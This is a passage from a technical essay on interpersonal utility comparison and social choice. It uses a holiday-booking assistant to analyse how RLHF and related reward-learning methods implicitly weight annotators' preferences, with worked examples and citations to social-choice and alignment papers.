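If δ is zero, the person's scale has no natural unit. Otherwise, one can choose the unit that makes δ either 1 or −1. Luce proposed that outcomes for two people are equal when they have the same number on scales of this kind. He thought his own δ for money was −1, which would limit the utility of any gain to at most 1.

But suppose Bob got three times as much satisfaction from everything. His δ would fall to a third of its old value, and his choices and rescaled numbers would stay the same. Luce's method gives each person a well-defined unit, but these units are equal only by definition, as Luce himself says.

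### How often people waver

People don't always choose the same way twice, and their inconsistency seems to carry information about strength. If Bob picks the city over the mountains nine times in ten but the city over the lake only six times in ten, the first gap is presumably larger. The Bradley–Terry model makes this precise. Each time a person compares two options, a random disturbance shifts the utility of each, and the person picks whichever comes out higher. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

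*P* = σ(Δ*u* / τ), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>).

Here Δ*u* is the utility of *x* minus that of *y*, and τ is the person's response noise. The probability is one half when Δ*u* is zero and approaches 1 as Δ*u* grows relative to τ. Halpern and Micha note that under other assumptions about the noise, other curves replace σ.

Suppose Ann prefers the mountains to the city by a gap of 1, and her noise is also 1. She chooses the mountains σ(1), or 73%, of the time. If Bob prefers the city by a gap of 2 and his noise is 2, he chooses the city σ(2/2), or 73%, of the time. Halving all of Bob's gaps and his noise would leave his choice frequencies unchanged, so the assistant could not tell the two cases apart however many choices it recorded. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same fact to simulate careless human labellers. Doubling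 a simulated labeller's noise is equivalent to halving every gap, so the labeller's accuracy on a pair falls from 90% to 75%.

Choice frequencies therefore measure each person's gaps in units of that person's own noise. On these scales, *c* is the ratio of Bob's noise to Ann's, both measured in satisfaction or whatever else the designer is comparing. Nobody can infer that ratio from the frequencies, so a designer who assumes it is 1 is already making an interpersonal comparison.

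The assumption that everyone's choices are equally noisy is easy to miss. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator a personal utility function but gives them all the same noise level, τ, which it then sets to 1 "for simplicity". Setting τ to 1 is harmless, since any common unit would do, but using the same τ for everyone already assumes a comparison between annotators. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports the standard result that Bradley–Terry data fix the utilities of a finite set of items up to an additive constant, provided that the observed choices link the items closely enough. The unit in this result likewise comes from fixing the noise in advance, not from the data.

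The proviso about links also matters because, if Bob never chose the lake over the city, the model would fit best with an infinite gap between them. A person who was merely decisive would then seem to have infinitely strong preferences.

Allowing each person a separate noise level doesn't solve the problem. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes models in which all annotators share one score for each item, and each annotator has a personal precision that multiplies the gaps between scores. An annotator with low precision chooses almost at random, so the model treats that person as unreliable and gives them less influence. This is sensible when people are estimating the same thing, such as which of two buildings is taller. But Ann and Bob want different things. Bob may waver because he doesn't much mind where he goes, in which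 case he has less at stake, or because he is tired and clicks the wrong button, in which case he may care about the city as much as Ann cares about the mountains.

Noise may also vary between one person's choices. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) discusses models in which choices become more random when the options are hard to compare, for instance because they require trading off several unlike attributes. Bob might then waver between the lake and the city because they differ in so many ways, even if the gap between them is large. His choice frequencies would then misstate even the relative sizes of his own gaps, which the gambles measured correctly.

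*Time will tell* (2018) points out that noise, like utility, is latent, so a designer can't check any of this by looking at the noise. Assumptions about noise can change the conclusions that researchers draw about even one person's preferences. From one data set the paper cites, Buschena and Zilberman (2000) concluded that the standard theory of choice under risk needed replacing if noise was constant, but couldn't be improved on if noise was allowed to vary. *Time will tell* proposes using response times as well, and derives a condition on them under which an observer can recover a person's preferences without assumptions about the noise. This helps with one person at a time, but comparing Bob with Ann would require assuming that equally fast decisions indicate equal gaps in utility, when Bob may simply decide faster than Ann.

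Economists who estimate how tastes vary across a population face the same limit. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) shows how to recover the distribution of individual utilities from choice data, and notes that the units of those utilities depend on the analyst's scale assumption.

### Arrow's theorem and Sen's extension

The assistant could perhaps avoid needing *k* by using a rule that goes straight from people's rankings to a decision, but Arrow's theorem of 1950 limits which rules are possible. With three or more options, no such rule can respect unanimous preferences and meet Arrow's other conditions without a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that the rule may declare ties but must never produce a cycle, and that a dictator is someone whose every strict preference the rule follows regardless of what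 the others want. Another condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved the theorem for two people and three options in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, so his proof fits the holiday. Suppose the rule ranks the mountains above the lake whenever Ann prefers the mountains and Bob prefers the lake. Now let Ann rank mountains, lake, city, and let Bob rank lake, city, mountains. The rule puts the mountains above the lake by assumption, and the lake above the city because both travellers do, so it must put the mountains above the city, although Bob disagrees. By independence, it must do so whenever Ann prefers the mountains to the city and Bob prefers the city, whatever they think of the lake. Similar steps show that the rule follows Ann's preference on every other pair, which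 makes her a dictator. If the rule sides with Bob at the start instead, the same argument makes him the dictator.

To avoid a dictator, the rule must therefore declare a tie whenever the two travellers disagree about a pair. Suppose Ann again ranks mountains, lake, city, and Bob ranks city, mountains, lake. They disagree about the mountains and the city, and about the lake and the city, so the rule must declare a tie in both pairs. The mountains and the lake must then tie with each other. But both travellers prefer the mountains to the lake, so the rule must also rank the mountains higher, and no rule can do both.

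The forced ties show why the missing information matters. A person settling a disagreement between Ann and Bob would ask which of them minded more, but a rule that uses only the direction of each preference can't take that into account.

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds when cardinal scales record the sizes of people's preferences, if each person's scale can stretch and shift separately. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) said that adding cardinality without comparisons "does not change Arrow's impossibility theorem at all". Ann's scores for the mountains and the city are 1 and 0. Multiplying her scale by 30 and adding 20 turns them into 50 and 20, and other multipliers and constants can turn them into any two numbers in the same order. If the rule must give the same answer after every such change, its answer can depend on the order of her two scores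 but not on the gap between them. Her scale also shows where the lake falls between the other two, but the independence condition rules out using the lake to rank the mountains against the city. The rule can therefore use only people's rankings, so Arrow's proof applies again.

Allowing comparisons of gains removes the impossibility in Arrow's theorem. According to *Welfarist Control Design*, the continuous rules that then satisfy the unanimity and independence conditions are weighted sums of people's utilities, so a designer who takes this route needs a *k*.

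Another escape is to give up independence. Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, do this for electricity grids that can't accept all the power from people's rooftop solar panels. They compare each household's position with two reference points, a fallback and the best it could hope for, without assuming that an extra kilowatt is worth the same to different households. This is a form of normalization rule. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) goes further and calls it an unfortunate idea to impose independence on every ethical method of combining preferences. It also blames the economist Paul Samuelson's restrictive criterion of meaningfulness for leaving economists without an accepted language for any information about utility beyond what choices reveal.

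Both criticisms seem fair, and they show that Arrow's theorem alone doesn't make interpersonal comparisons unavoidable. But the argument about the two hypotheses doesn't assume independence. Even if someone drops that condition and uses a third option to set the scales, people's choices provide no evidence that a unit represents the same amount of satisfaction for each person.

A designer may not need an exact *k*, however. Sen gives the example of Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the total loss of all the other Romans. We can be confident of this from what we know about fire and people, without matching everyone's utilities precisely. In the holiday example, evidence that *k* lies between 4/7 and 2 would be enough to book the lake. Private choices can't narrow *k* even to that range, since they are consistent with every positive *k*.

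### Gifts and votes

Strictly, the proof covers only the choices people make for themselves, not gifts or joint bookings. Suppose Ann has to book for both travellers and chooses the lake, although alone she would go to the mountains. Her choice depends on a *k*, the weight she gives to Bob. If she adds the two scales as the assistant does, her *k* is between 4/7 and 2, and more such choices could narrow that range as far as we like.

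Ann's bookings reveal her own effective weight, *k*, which combines her belief about *c* with how much she cares about Bob. Her bookings can't separate the two any more than a designer's can. If she were entirely selfish, her *k* would be zero, even though Bob's satisfaction would be just as great. Bob's bookings would reveal another *k*, and we couldn't tell from the two sets of bookings whose is correct.

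Narens and Luce show that even when two people agree about whose preference is stronger, their agreement does not establish that they are right. They observe that couples increasingly agree about this as they get to know each other, and suspect that such agreement is the main reason people believe in interpersonal comparisons. Suppose Ann counts each unit on Bob's scale as three of hers, and Bob counts each unit on Ann's as a third of one of his. They will agree about every comparison between them and, if both judge joint outcomes by adding, about every joint choice. But they would agree just as completely if both numbers were 1, or if Ann's were 10 and Bob's a tenth. Narens and Luce add that such agreement can arise because one person announces a set of comparisons and the other adopts it.

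The economist Ian Little thought it absurd to doubt interpersonal comparisons of utility. If a man looks and acts miserable for years, and all his friends agree that he is, Little thought it nonsense to suppose he might secretly be the happiest of men. He has a point, but his evidence includes the man's speech and demeanour as well as his choices. A couple's agreement is worth more when it rests on years of observing each other than when one of them has given in, and the agreement alone doesn't show which happened.

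Votes on redistribution raise similar problems. Suppose a proposal would take £100 from each rich person and give £60 to each of an equal number of poor people, with the rest lost in administration. If a voter has no stake in the result and cares only about the total weighted gain, a yes vote implies that they give a pound at least 5/3 as much weight when a poor person has it. This bounds the voter's effective weight, which still combines belief and moral judgment. Such spectators' judgments are useful evidence of another kind. A voter who expects to receive the £60 may vote yes without comparing anyone. Arrow allowed for other motives too: one person might rank societies by their own relative income, and another by how equal incomes are. Sen concluded that voting data offer no direct way to compare people's well-being, and added that people who don't vote are missing from the data.

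A system that learns from such choices also has to decide how to treat people's concern for each other. If Ann's scale already includes her wish that Bob enjoy himself, adding Bob's scale to hers counts his enjoyment twice. Arrow held that deciding which preferences are relevant is itself a value judgment. If Ann books the lake for two for Bob's sake, an assistant that treats those bookings as evidence of her own tastes will conclude that she likes the lake best, and she may never get to go to the mountains.

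## How preference training of language models weighs people

The holiday assistant has a record of which bookings Ann made and which Bob made. Developers of language models usually discard this kind of information. In what we will call pooled preference training, they fit one reward model to many people's pairwise choices without recording who made them. Private choices don't determine the effective weight *k* even when we know who made them, but the finished model still favours some people's preferences over others' when they conflict, so it has effective weights of some kind. These weights come from the shape of the curve used in fitting, the mix of answers in the dataset and the makeup of the annotator pool, and usually nobody chose them.

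### From choices to a trained model

Halpern and colleagues describe the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer generates two answers to a prompt and asks an annotator which is better. The dataset records the prompt, the winner and the loser. The developer then fits a reward model, a function *r* that gives every answer a single score. To do this, the developer assumes that one Bradley–Terry formula describes everybody, so that a random annotator picks A over B with probability σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), and chooses the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

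Finally, the developer trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for departing from how it wrote before. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times *e*<sup>*s* × *r*</sup>, where *r* is the answer's score and *s* is larger when the penalty is weaker.

This procedure makes sense if annotators are all judging the same thing and differ only by mistake. When they want different things, the reward model describes a single imaginary person whose utilities best explain everyone's choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this person a "mythical user". Direct preference optimization, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, is equivalent to RLHF in the paper's analysis.

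### Seventy people against thirty

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit, and 30% prefer B by 5. Utility here means strength of preference. We also suppose, for now, that everyone's units are the same size and everyone's response noise is 1, so the conversion rate *c* between any two people is 1. Average utility favours B by 0.8:

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8.

A's supporters each pick A σ(1) = 73.1% of the time, and B's supporters pick A σ(−5) = 0.7% of the time. In the pooled dataset, A therefore wins

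0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 0.7% = 51.4%

of the comparisons. The reward model has to match that percentage with a single gap, and σ(0.055) is 51.4%, so it scores A higher by 0.055. This is a tiny lead, but the last step of training magnifies it. If *s* is 20, A's odds against B triple, and with a weak enough penalty the model almost always answers A.

The response curve causes this. It is steep near indifference and flattens as preferences get stronger, because nobody can pick their favourite more than 100% of the time. The table shows how far one person's choices push the pooled rate away from 50%, in total and per unit of utility.

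| Strength of preference | Picks favourite | Push, in points | Push per unit | *k*, relative to a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 38.1 | 19.0 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 49.3 | 9.9 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 100.0% | 50.0 | 2.5 | 0.11 |

Pooled training thus gives a unit of utility for one of B's supporters a weight *k* of 0.43 relative to a unit for one of A's. B would need a *k* above 0.47 to win. Since we set *c* to 1, the discount comes entirely from the moral weight *w*, which is 0.43 for B's supporters even though they differ from A's only in caring more.

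The result would be the same if the 30% cared even more. An unlimited preference for B would move the pooled rate 0.3 × 50 = 15 points towards B, but the 70% would still move it 0.7 × 23.1 = 16.2 points towards A. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) uses the same two groups and lets the minority's preference grow without limit. The loss then grows without limit too, and the fitted reward still favours A.

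A more general version of the result assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that the differences between paired answers follow a normal distribution. The pooled reward then points in the direction of a weighted average of everyone's preferences, with each person's weight proportional to the average variance of their choices. Someone who picks an answer half the time has a variance of 0.25 on that pair, while someone who picks it 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01 and so has almost no influence.

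Noisier annotators would improve the result. If everyone's noise were 5 instead of 1, the same preferences would fall on the steeper part of the curve. A would then win only 46.6% of comparisons, so the reward model would correctly favour B.

People's weights can come from the annotator pool as well as from the curve. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* considers a model that answers in the proportions the reward model predicts, without the final optimization for high scores. If utilities are weighted sums of features and training questions resemble later ones, each person's expected utility is the same under this model as under one that copies a random annotator's choice on each question. People's weights then depend on how often they appear in the pool. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) raises the same problem, noting that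 a model trained on the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't optimize society's preferences.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

When a prompt has more than two answers, the outcome also depends on which answers the developer included. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that pooled training ranks answers by their Borda count, a score from an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a random annotator prefers it to another answer from the set. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each answer any score. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the actual win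 rates come in the same order. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity back through several rediscoveries to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone always chooses according to their ranking, and all pairs come up equally often. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most people prefer A to B. Without C in the dataset, A would have scored highest. Including C changes the top answer from the majority's first choice to the minority's, even though nobody prefers C to B and C may be only a clumsy paraphrase of B.

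Siththaranjan and colleagues give a formula that explains why. When people choose without noise, an answer's Borda count is the average, over people, of the fraction of answers each person ranks below it. Pooled training therefore compares people by position in a ranking, and it faces Hausman's difficulty that the number of alternatives below a position depends on how one divides them up. This problem arises in practice because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proposed giving less weight to answers that have close neighbours in the dataset, and proved that near-copies then have little effect on the rewards. A developer who uses this method must still decide how to measure closeness.

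Small decisions about data processing matter as much. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace the individual labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting. A beats both rivals by majority, so the same choices would now give A the highest score, favouring the 60% again. The 60% could also put A first by falsely reporting that they preferred C to B, which would lower B's average win rate to 40%.

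Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count correctly ranks answers by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for every answer, so that no answer is more divisive than another. In their example of a failure, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its users' feedback. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which aid low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, and the students who need them lose far more than the others gain.

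They add, reasonably, that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A flattened response limits any one fanatic's influence. But a developer who wants this protection can choose how strong to make it, whereas pooled training applies the same discount to fanatics and to students who can't otherwise pay for college.

Their method predicts a spread of scores for each answer, so a developer can at least see where people disagree. They tested it on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in predicted scores after training on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% after training on the harmlessness labels alone, and 53% after training on both. An auditor could use such a drop to detect a hidden conflict, but would still need weights to resolve it.

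### When everyone agrees and still loses

Real reward models have to generalize to answers nobody has rated, so they can't set each answer's score independently. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge and colleagues asked whether such models meet basic conditions from voting theory. One condition, unanimity, is that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should score higher. They proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, fitting it with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a wide class of similar losses, can violate unanimity.

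A small case shows how. Suppose the reward model scores answers on jokes and examples. Jokes please 90% of people and annoy the rest. Everyone likes examples a little, but cares more about jokes. The dataset has pairs of three kinds:

- One answer has one more joke, and 90% choose it.
- One answer has ten more jokes and five more examples, and the same 90% choose it.
- One answer has one more example, and everyone chooses it. These pairs are a twentieth as common as each of the other two kinds.

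The first kind of pair suggests that a joke is worth a lot. If so, ten extra jokes should win almost every time, but they win only 90% of the time, and the model can fit this only by giving the five examples a negative score. The best fit gives about +1.4 per joke and −2.4 per example, so the answer that everyone prefers in the third kind of pair scores lower.

This failure differs from underweighting a minority. Any sum of people's utilities with positive weights *k* respects a unanimous preference, so no set of positive weights describes what the system does here.

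Halpern and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to more flexible reward models. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, the same two researchers showed in 2026 that reweighting the loss can restore unanimity and agreement with pairwise majorities. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes a different, earlier approach by Ge and colleagues, who adapted a voting rule to rewards of this form. Unanimity and agreement with pairwise majorities use only the direction of each preference, so they need no comparison between people. For the same reason, a developer can't use them to determine that B was the better answer in the 70/30 example.

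### How much average utility is at stake

Gölz and colleagues measured the loss in average utility by distortion, as in research on voting rules. Distortion here is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average a method achieves. They assumed that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the same response noise, 1/β.

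The table compares bounds for pooled training and Nash learning from human feedback, assuming unlimited data. Nash learning uses the pairwise win rates directly to look for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote between the two.

| Method | Model may give any answer | Model must stay close to its original behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and direct preference optimization | At least about β when β is large; at most of order β² | Can grow exponentially with β, or without any limit if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently |
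| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

The figure given as "about β/2" is exactly (β/2) × (1 + *e*<sup>−β</sup>) / (1 − *e*<sup>−β</sup>). If people pick the worst possible answer over the best one in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6 and the figure is 2.34, so Nash learning achieves at least 43% of the best possible average. For RLHF without the closeness requirement, the guarantee is the square of that figure, about 5.5.

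No method can do better with one comparison per person, because different populations can produce the same data. The 70/30 population picks A 51.4% of the time, and so does a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.055. Average utility is higher for B in the first population and for A in the second. The proof by Gölz and colleagues uses a small minority who care strongly about one answer and a large majority who very slightly prefer each of the others to it. They set the group sizes so that comparisons between any two answers split evenly, which makes it impossible to tell from the data which answer the minority cares about.

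Nash learning's better guarantee doesn't help in the 70/30 example either. A wins the vote, so Nash learning also chooses A. If we divide all the utilities by 5 to fit them between 0 and 1, the average utility is 0.14 for A and 0.30 for B, a ratio of 2.1. The guarantee at the corresponding β of 5 allows a ratio of up to 2.5, so it doesn't rule out choosing the worse answer here.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed that the exponential loss in the earlier bound for RLHF comes from a mismatch between the answers used in training and those the original model gives. In the cases behind that bound, most training comparisons involve an answer that the original model almost never gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but gets the order of the remaining answers wrong, and the closeness requirement then forces the language model to choose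 among the remaining answers. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analysed RLHF with a cap on rewards and found that, in a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows roughly as β × *B*, where *B* bounds how far the two distributions of answers differ on a logarithmic scale. When the training answers come from the original model itself, distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. They conclude that RLHF is a decent way to maximise average utility. That seems fair as a statement about worst cases, provided that people's utilities share a scale.

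Procaccia and colleagues also use Bradley–Terry choices, but don't cap anyone's utility. They prove that, for any algorithm, the learned reward can lie arbitrarily far from the population's average, even with two people, two answers and unlimited data. If A wins 51% of the time, both people might prefer A by 0.04, or one might prefer A by 100 and the other B by 3.9, so that the average gap is 48. Replacing 100 with a million would leave the win rate at 51%. Gölz and colleagues get a finite bound because they assume that nobody can have more than 1 unit at stake, and that assumption is already an interpersonal comparison.

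### What the sign estimator recovers

Aouad and colleagues proposed a small change to the fitting step. The usual loss penalizes the reward model according to how improbable it makes each recorded choice. Their sign estimator instead looks for the reward function that agrees with as many choices as possible, regardless of the size of the gaps in reward between options. The method doesn't require identifying who made each choice, and it fits into existing training systems. Exact optimization is computationally hard, so they use a smooth approximation.

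Preference training recovers the order of average utilities if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that every deviation in one direction is matched by an equally common deviation of the same size in the other. The option that wins more than half of the comparisons in a pair then always has the higher average utility, so counting wins is enough to recover the order. If utilities are weighted sums of features, training recovers the direction of the average preference vector but not its length.

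The 70/30 population isn't symmetric. The average gap is −0.8, with 70% of people 1.8 above it and 30% 4.2 below it. A wins 51.4% of the comparisons, so the sign estimator favours A as well. The symmetry assumption excludes cases where a small group has a great deal at stake, like the students who need Pell Grants.

Symmetry may still be a fair approximation for everyday requests. Aouad and colleagues tested their method without imposing it, on 200 simulated people based on interviews with real people. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that each simulated person would prefer one answer to another, across 43,834 pairs. The sign estimator reduced the angle between the learned and true average preference vectors from 63° with standard training to 41°, and reduced disagreement with the average preference from 12% to 8%. However, they computed the "true" utilities from the choice probabilities,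 so the test shows that the method recovers an average of people's utilities in units of each person's own response noise, assuming those units are equal.

### Lost intensity and the missing scale

Pooled training can fail by losing information about how strongly people hold their preferences, which would matter if those strengths could be compared between people. It can also fail because there may be no common scale on which to compare them.

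Better data can recover the intensity of people's preferences. If the developer records who made each choice and asks people about the same pair repeatedly, the dataset will show that 30% of people pick B 99.3% of the time and the other 70% pick A 73.1% of the time. These rates correspond to gaps of 5 and 1, so the developer can average them and correctly choose B. Less data may be enough. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person identify the mix of preferences in a population, under some conditions on its structure, and that asking people to pick the best of three answers can do nearly as well.

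None of this supplies a common scale, because each person's recovered gap is still in units of their own noise. Suppose the 30% are more decisive, with a noise of 0.2, and prefer B by only 1 unit. They still pick B σ(1/0.2) = 99.3% of the time, so every choice rate is the same as before. But average utility now favours A, by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A developer who recorded names and recovered intensities would wrongly choose B, while pooled training would choose A, which is correct only by luck. To find out which case is true, the developer would need other evidence, such as what people would pay.

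Recovering intensities can make things worse if the scale is wrong. Pooling limits the damage, because no one's choice can move the pooled rate by more than 50 percentage points times their share of the comparisons, however large their utilities are. This is roughly a policy of one person, one vote. It may be defensible, but it needs a defense, and most developers describe the procedure as learning what people prefer.

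Most of the research assumes the common scale at the outset:

| Work | Assumption about people's scales |
|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Averages utilities over people, with their units already comparable |
| Gölz and colleagues | Utilities between 0 and 1, and the same β for everyone |
| Procaccia and colleagues | The same noise for everyone, with no cap on utilities |
| Aouad and colleagues | The same noise for everyone, and symmetric deviations |
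| *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* | The same noise for everyone, with welfare weights that the designer supplies |

These assumptions are legitimate in a proof that choices lose information about how intense preferences are. They even strengthen the impossibility results, which show that choices don't identify the best answer even if everyone's units of utility are equal. But the remedies rely on the same assumptions, so a developer can't use a distortion bound or a recovered average to establish whether a unit of one person's utility really equals a unit of another's.

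In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (October 2026) extended Nash learning to systems that can give different answers to different users. Their method achieves the optimal bound within every listed group at once, even when the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. They too assume a common β, and the test treats a rating point as worth the same to everyone.

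Serving people separately avoids some comparisons. If A's supporters and B's supporters can each have the option they prefer, nobody has to decide whose preference is stronger. But members of the same group may still disagree, and some outcomes, like Ann and Bob's holiday, are the same for everyone.

Where people must share an outcome, a developer can at least state the scale openly. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) estimates how much weight each stakeholder puts on various criteria and then averages the results. According to the paper, averaging requires a common normalization. It scales each person's vector of weights to length 1 and mentions making the weights sum to 1 as an alternative. The choice affects how much each person counts. Compared with someone who cares about a single criterion, a person who cares equally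 about two has about 1.4 times as much influence under the first rule as under the second.

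## Putting people on a common scale by rule

Designers who can't match people's units of utility usually rescale everyone's utilities by the same procedure and add the results. Such a procedure is called a normalization rule, and the scaling in the heart transplant project is an example. Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities, but his argument doesn't determine how to rescale them.

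### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that anyone who accepts three assumptions must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use a version that, applied to our assistant, comes to this:

- Each person evaluates gambles as expected utility theory requires, by the average utility of their outcomes.
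- The assistant's overall ranking of gambles obeys the same theory.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the assistant. If someone also finds it better, the assistant ranks it higher.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem with an example in which fruit is divided between two people, also called Ann and Bob. Both like bananas best and coconuts least. Their scores come from gambles, as on the holiday scales. Ann's score for an apple is *a*, which means she finds an apple exactly as good as a gamble that gives her a banana with chance *a* and otherwise a coconut, and Bob's score for a strawberry is *s*.

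The assistant needs its own scale, on which a banana each scores 1 and a coconut each scores 0. Let *g* be its score for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and *h* its score for the reverse. If Bob gets a coconut either way, giving Ann an apple must be exactly as good as giving her the gamble, so that outcome scores *a* × *g*. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann score *s* × *h*.

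Now consider two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses, so the assistant must rank the tosses equally. If *x* is its score for the apple and strawberry together, half of *x* equals half of *a* × *g* plus half of *s* × *h*, so

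*x* = *a* × *g* + *s* × *h*.

The numbers *g* and *h* set the comparison between Ann and Bob, and their ratio *h*/*g* is the effective weight *k*. The assumptions require both numbers to be positive and, because giving each person a banana scores 1, to sum to 1. They allow any such split, so *k* can be any positive number.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online post, applies the theorem to an AI that has to combine everyone's preferences. It recommends agreeing on a way to normalize people's utilities and then adding them, because an AI that does anything else may choose an option that is worse for everybody. Readers objected that a "utility monster", who gets far more utility from resources than anyone else, would then take everything. The author replied that one can multiply the monster's utility by a small number. That solves the problem, but the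 theorem would also allow a designer to shrink anyone else's utility in the same way.

One reader of the post questioned the assumption about the AI's own ranking. Suppose one agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips, another wants to turn it into staples, and each would have a 30% chance of winning a fight. An AI that leaves neither agent worse off than a fight would must prefer a coin toss between the two outcomes to either outcome for certain, which violates expected utility theory. The economist Peter Diamond raised a similar objection in 1967. If the mountains and the city are equally good overall, Harsanyi's assistant sees no advantage in tossing a coin between them, although the toss would give both travellers a chance of going to their preferred destination.

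Mononen shows in *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that relaxing this assumption can make the weights observable. An assistant's choices can reveal its weights separately from the units of people's utilities if it gives priority to whoever is worse off, but not if it only adds utilities. Suppose it converts Bob's scores into Ann's units, then ranks options by half the average score plus half the lower score. A converted unit then counts three times as much when it goes to the worse-off traveller. If an auditor finds that one unit on Bob's scale offsets six of Ann's in some situations and two-thirds of one in others, the assistant must be counting each of Bob's units as two of Ann's, since 2 × 3 is 6 and 2 ÷ 3 is two-thirds. The auditor has then found the comparison the designer built in, though that comparison may still be wrong.

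Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem come from choices between gambles and needn't measure anyone's welfare. Suppose Ann is indifferent between the lake and a gamble that gives her a 60% chance of the mountains and otherwise the city. The lake may be 60% of the way from the city to the mountains in satisfaction, or it may be only halfway and she dislikes risk. In reply, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, imagine an observer who already ranks certain outcomes by adding up people's welfare. If that observer can extend the ranking to gambles while meeting Harsanyi's conditions, then, given enough variety in the outcomes, the gamble-based utilities must match welfare except for the choice of zero and unit. Someone who thinks a person's caution is separate from her satisfaction has a reason to reject the assumption that the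 observer can do this. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues instead that "well-being" didn't refer to one precise quantity before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to choose the gamble-based one.

Harsanyi's defenders don't claim that the theorem supplies the weights. Fleurbaey and Mongin say that they haven't derived equal weights, and Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

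### Three ways to rescale

The simplest normalization rule is the 0-to-1 rule that Hausman discussed:

rescaled score = (score − worst) / (best − worst).

Economists call adding these scores relative utilitarianism. This rule sets *k* to Ann's range divided by Bob's. Its appeal is that nobody gains influence by having a larger range.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) derives the rule from conditions close to Arrow's. It keeps Harsanyi's assumptions and adds anonymity, which requires the ranking to stay the same if people swap preferences. The key step concerns options that are best for one person and worst for everyone else. In the original holiday problem, the mountains are best for Ann and worst for Bob, and the city is best for Bob and worst for Ann. Swapping the travellers' names has the same effect as swapping the destinations' names, so an impartial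 assistant must rank the two destinations equally. The total is 1 for the mountains and *k* for the city, so *k* must be 1.

A second rule gives everyone's scores the same variance:

rescaled score = (score − mean) / standard deviation.

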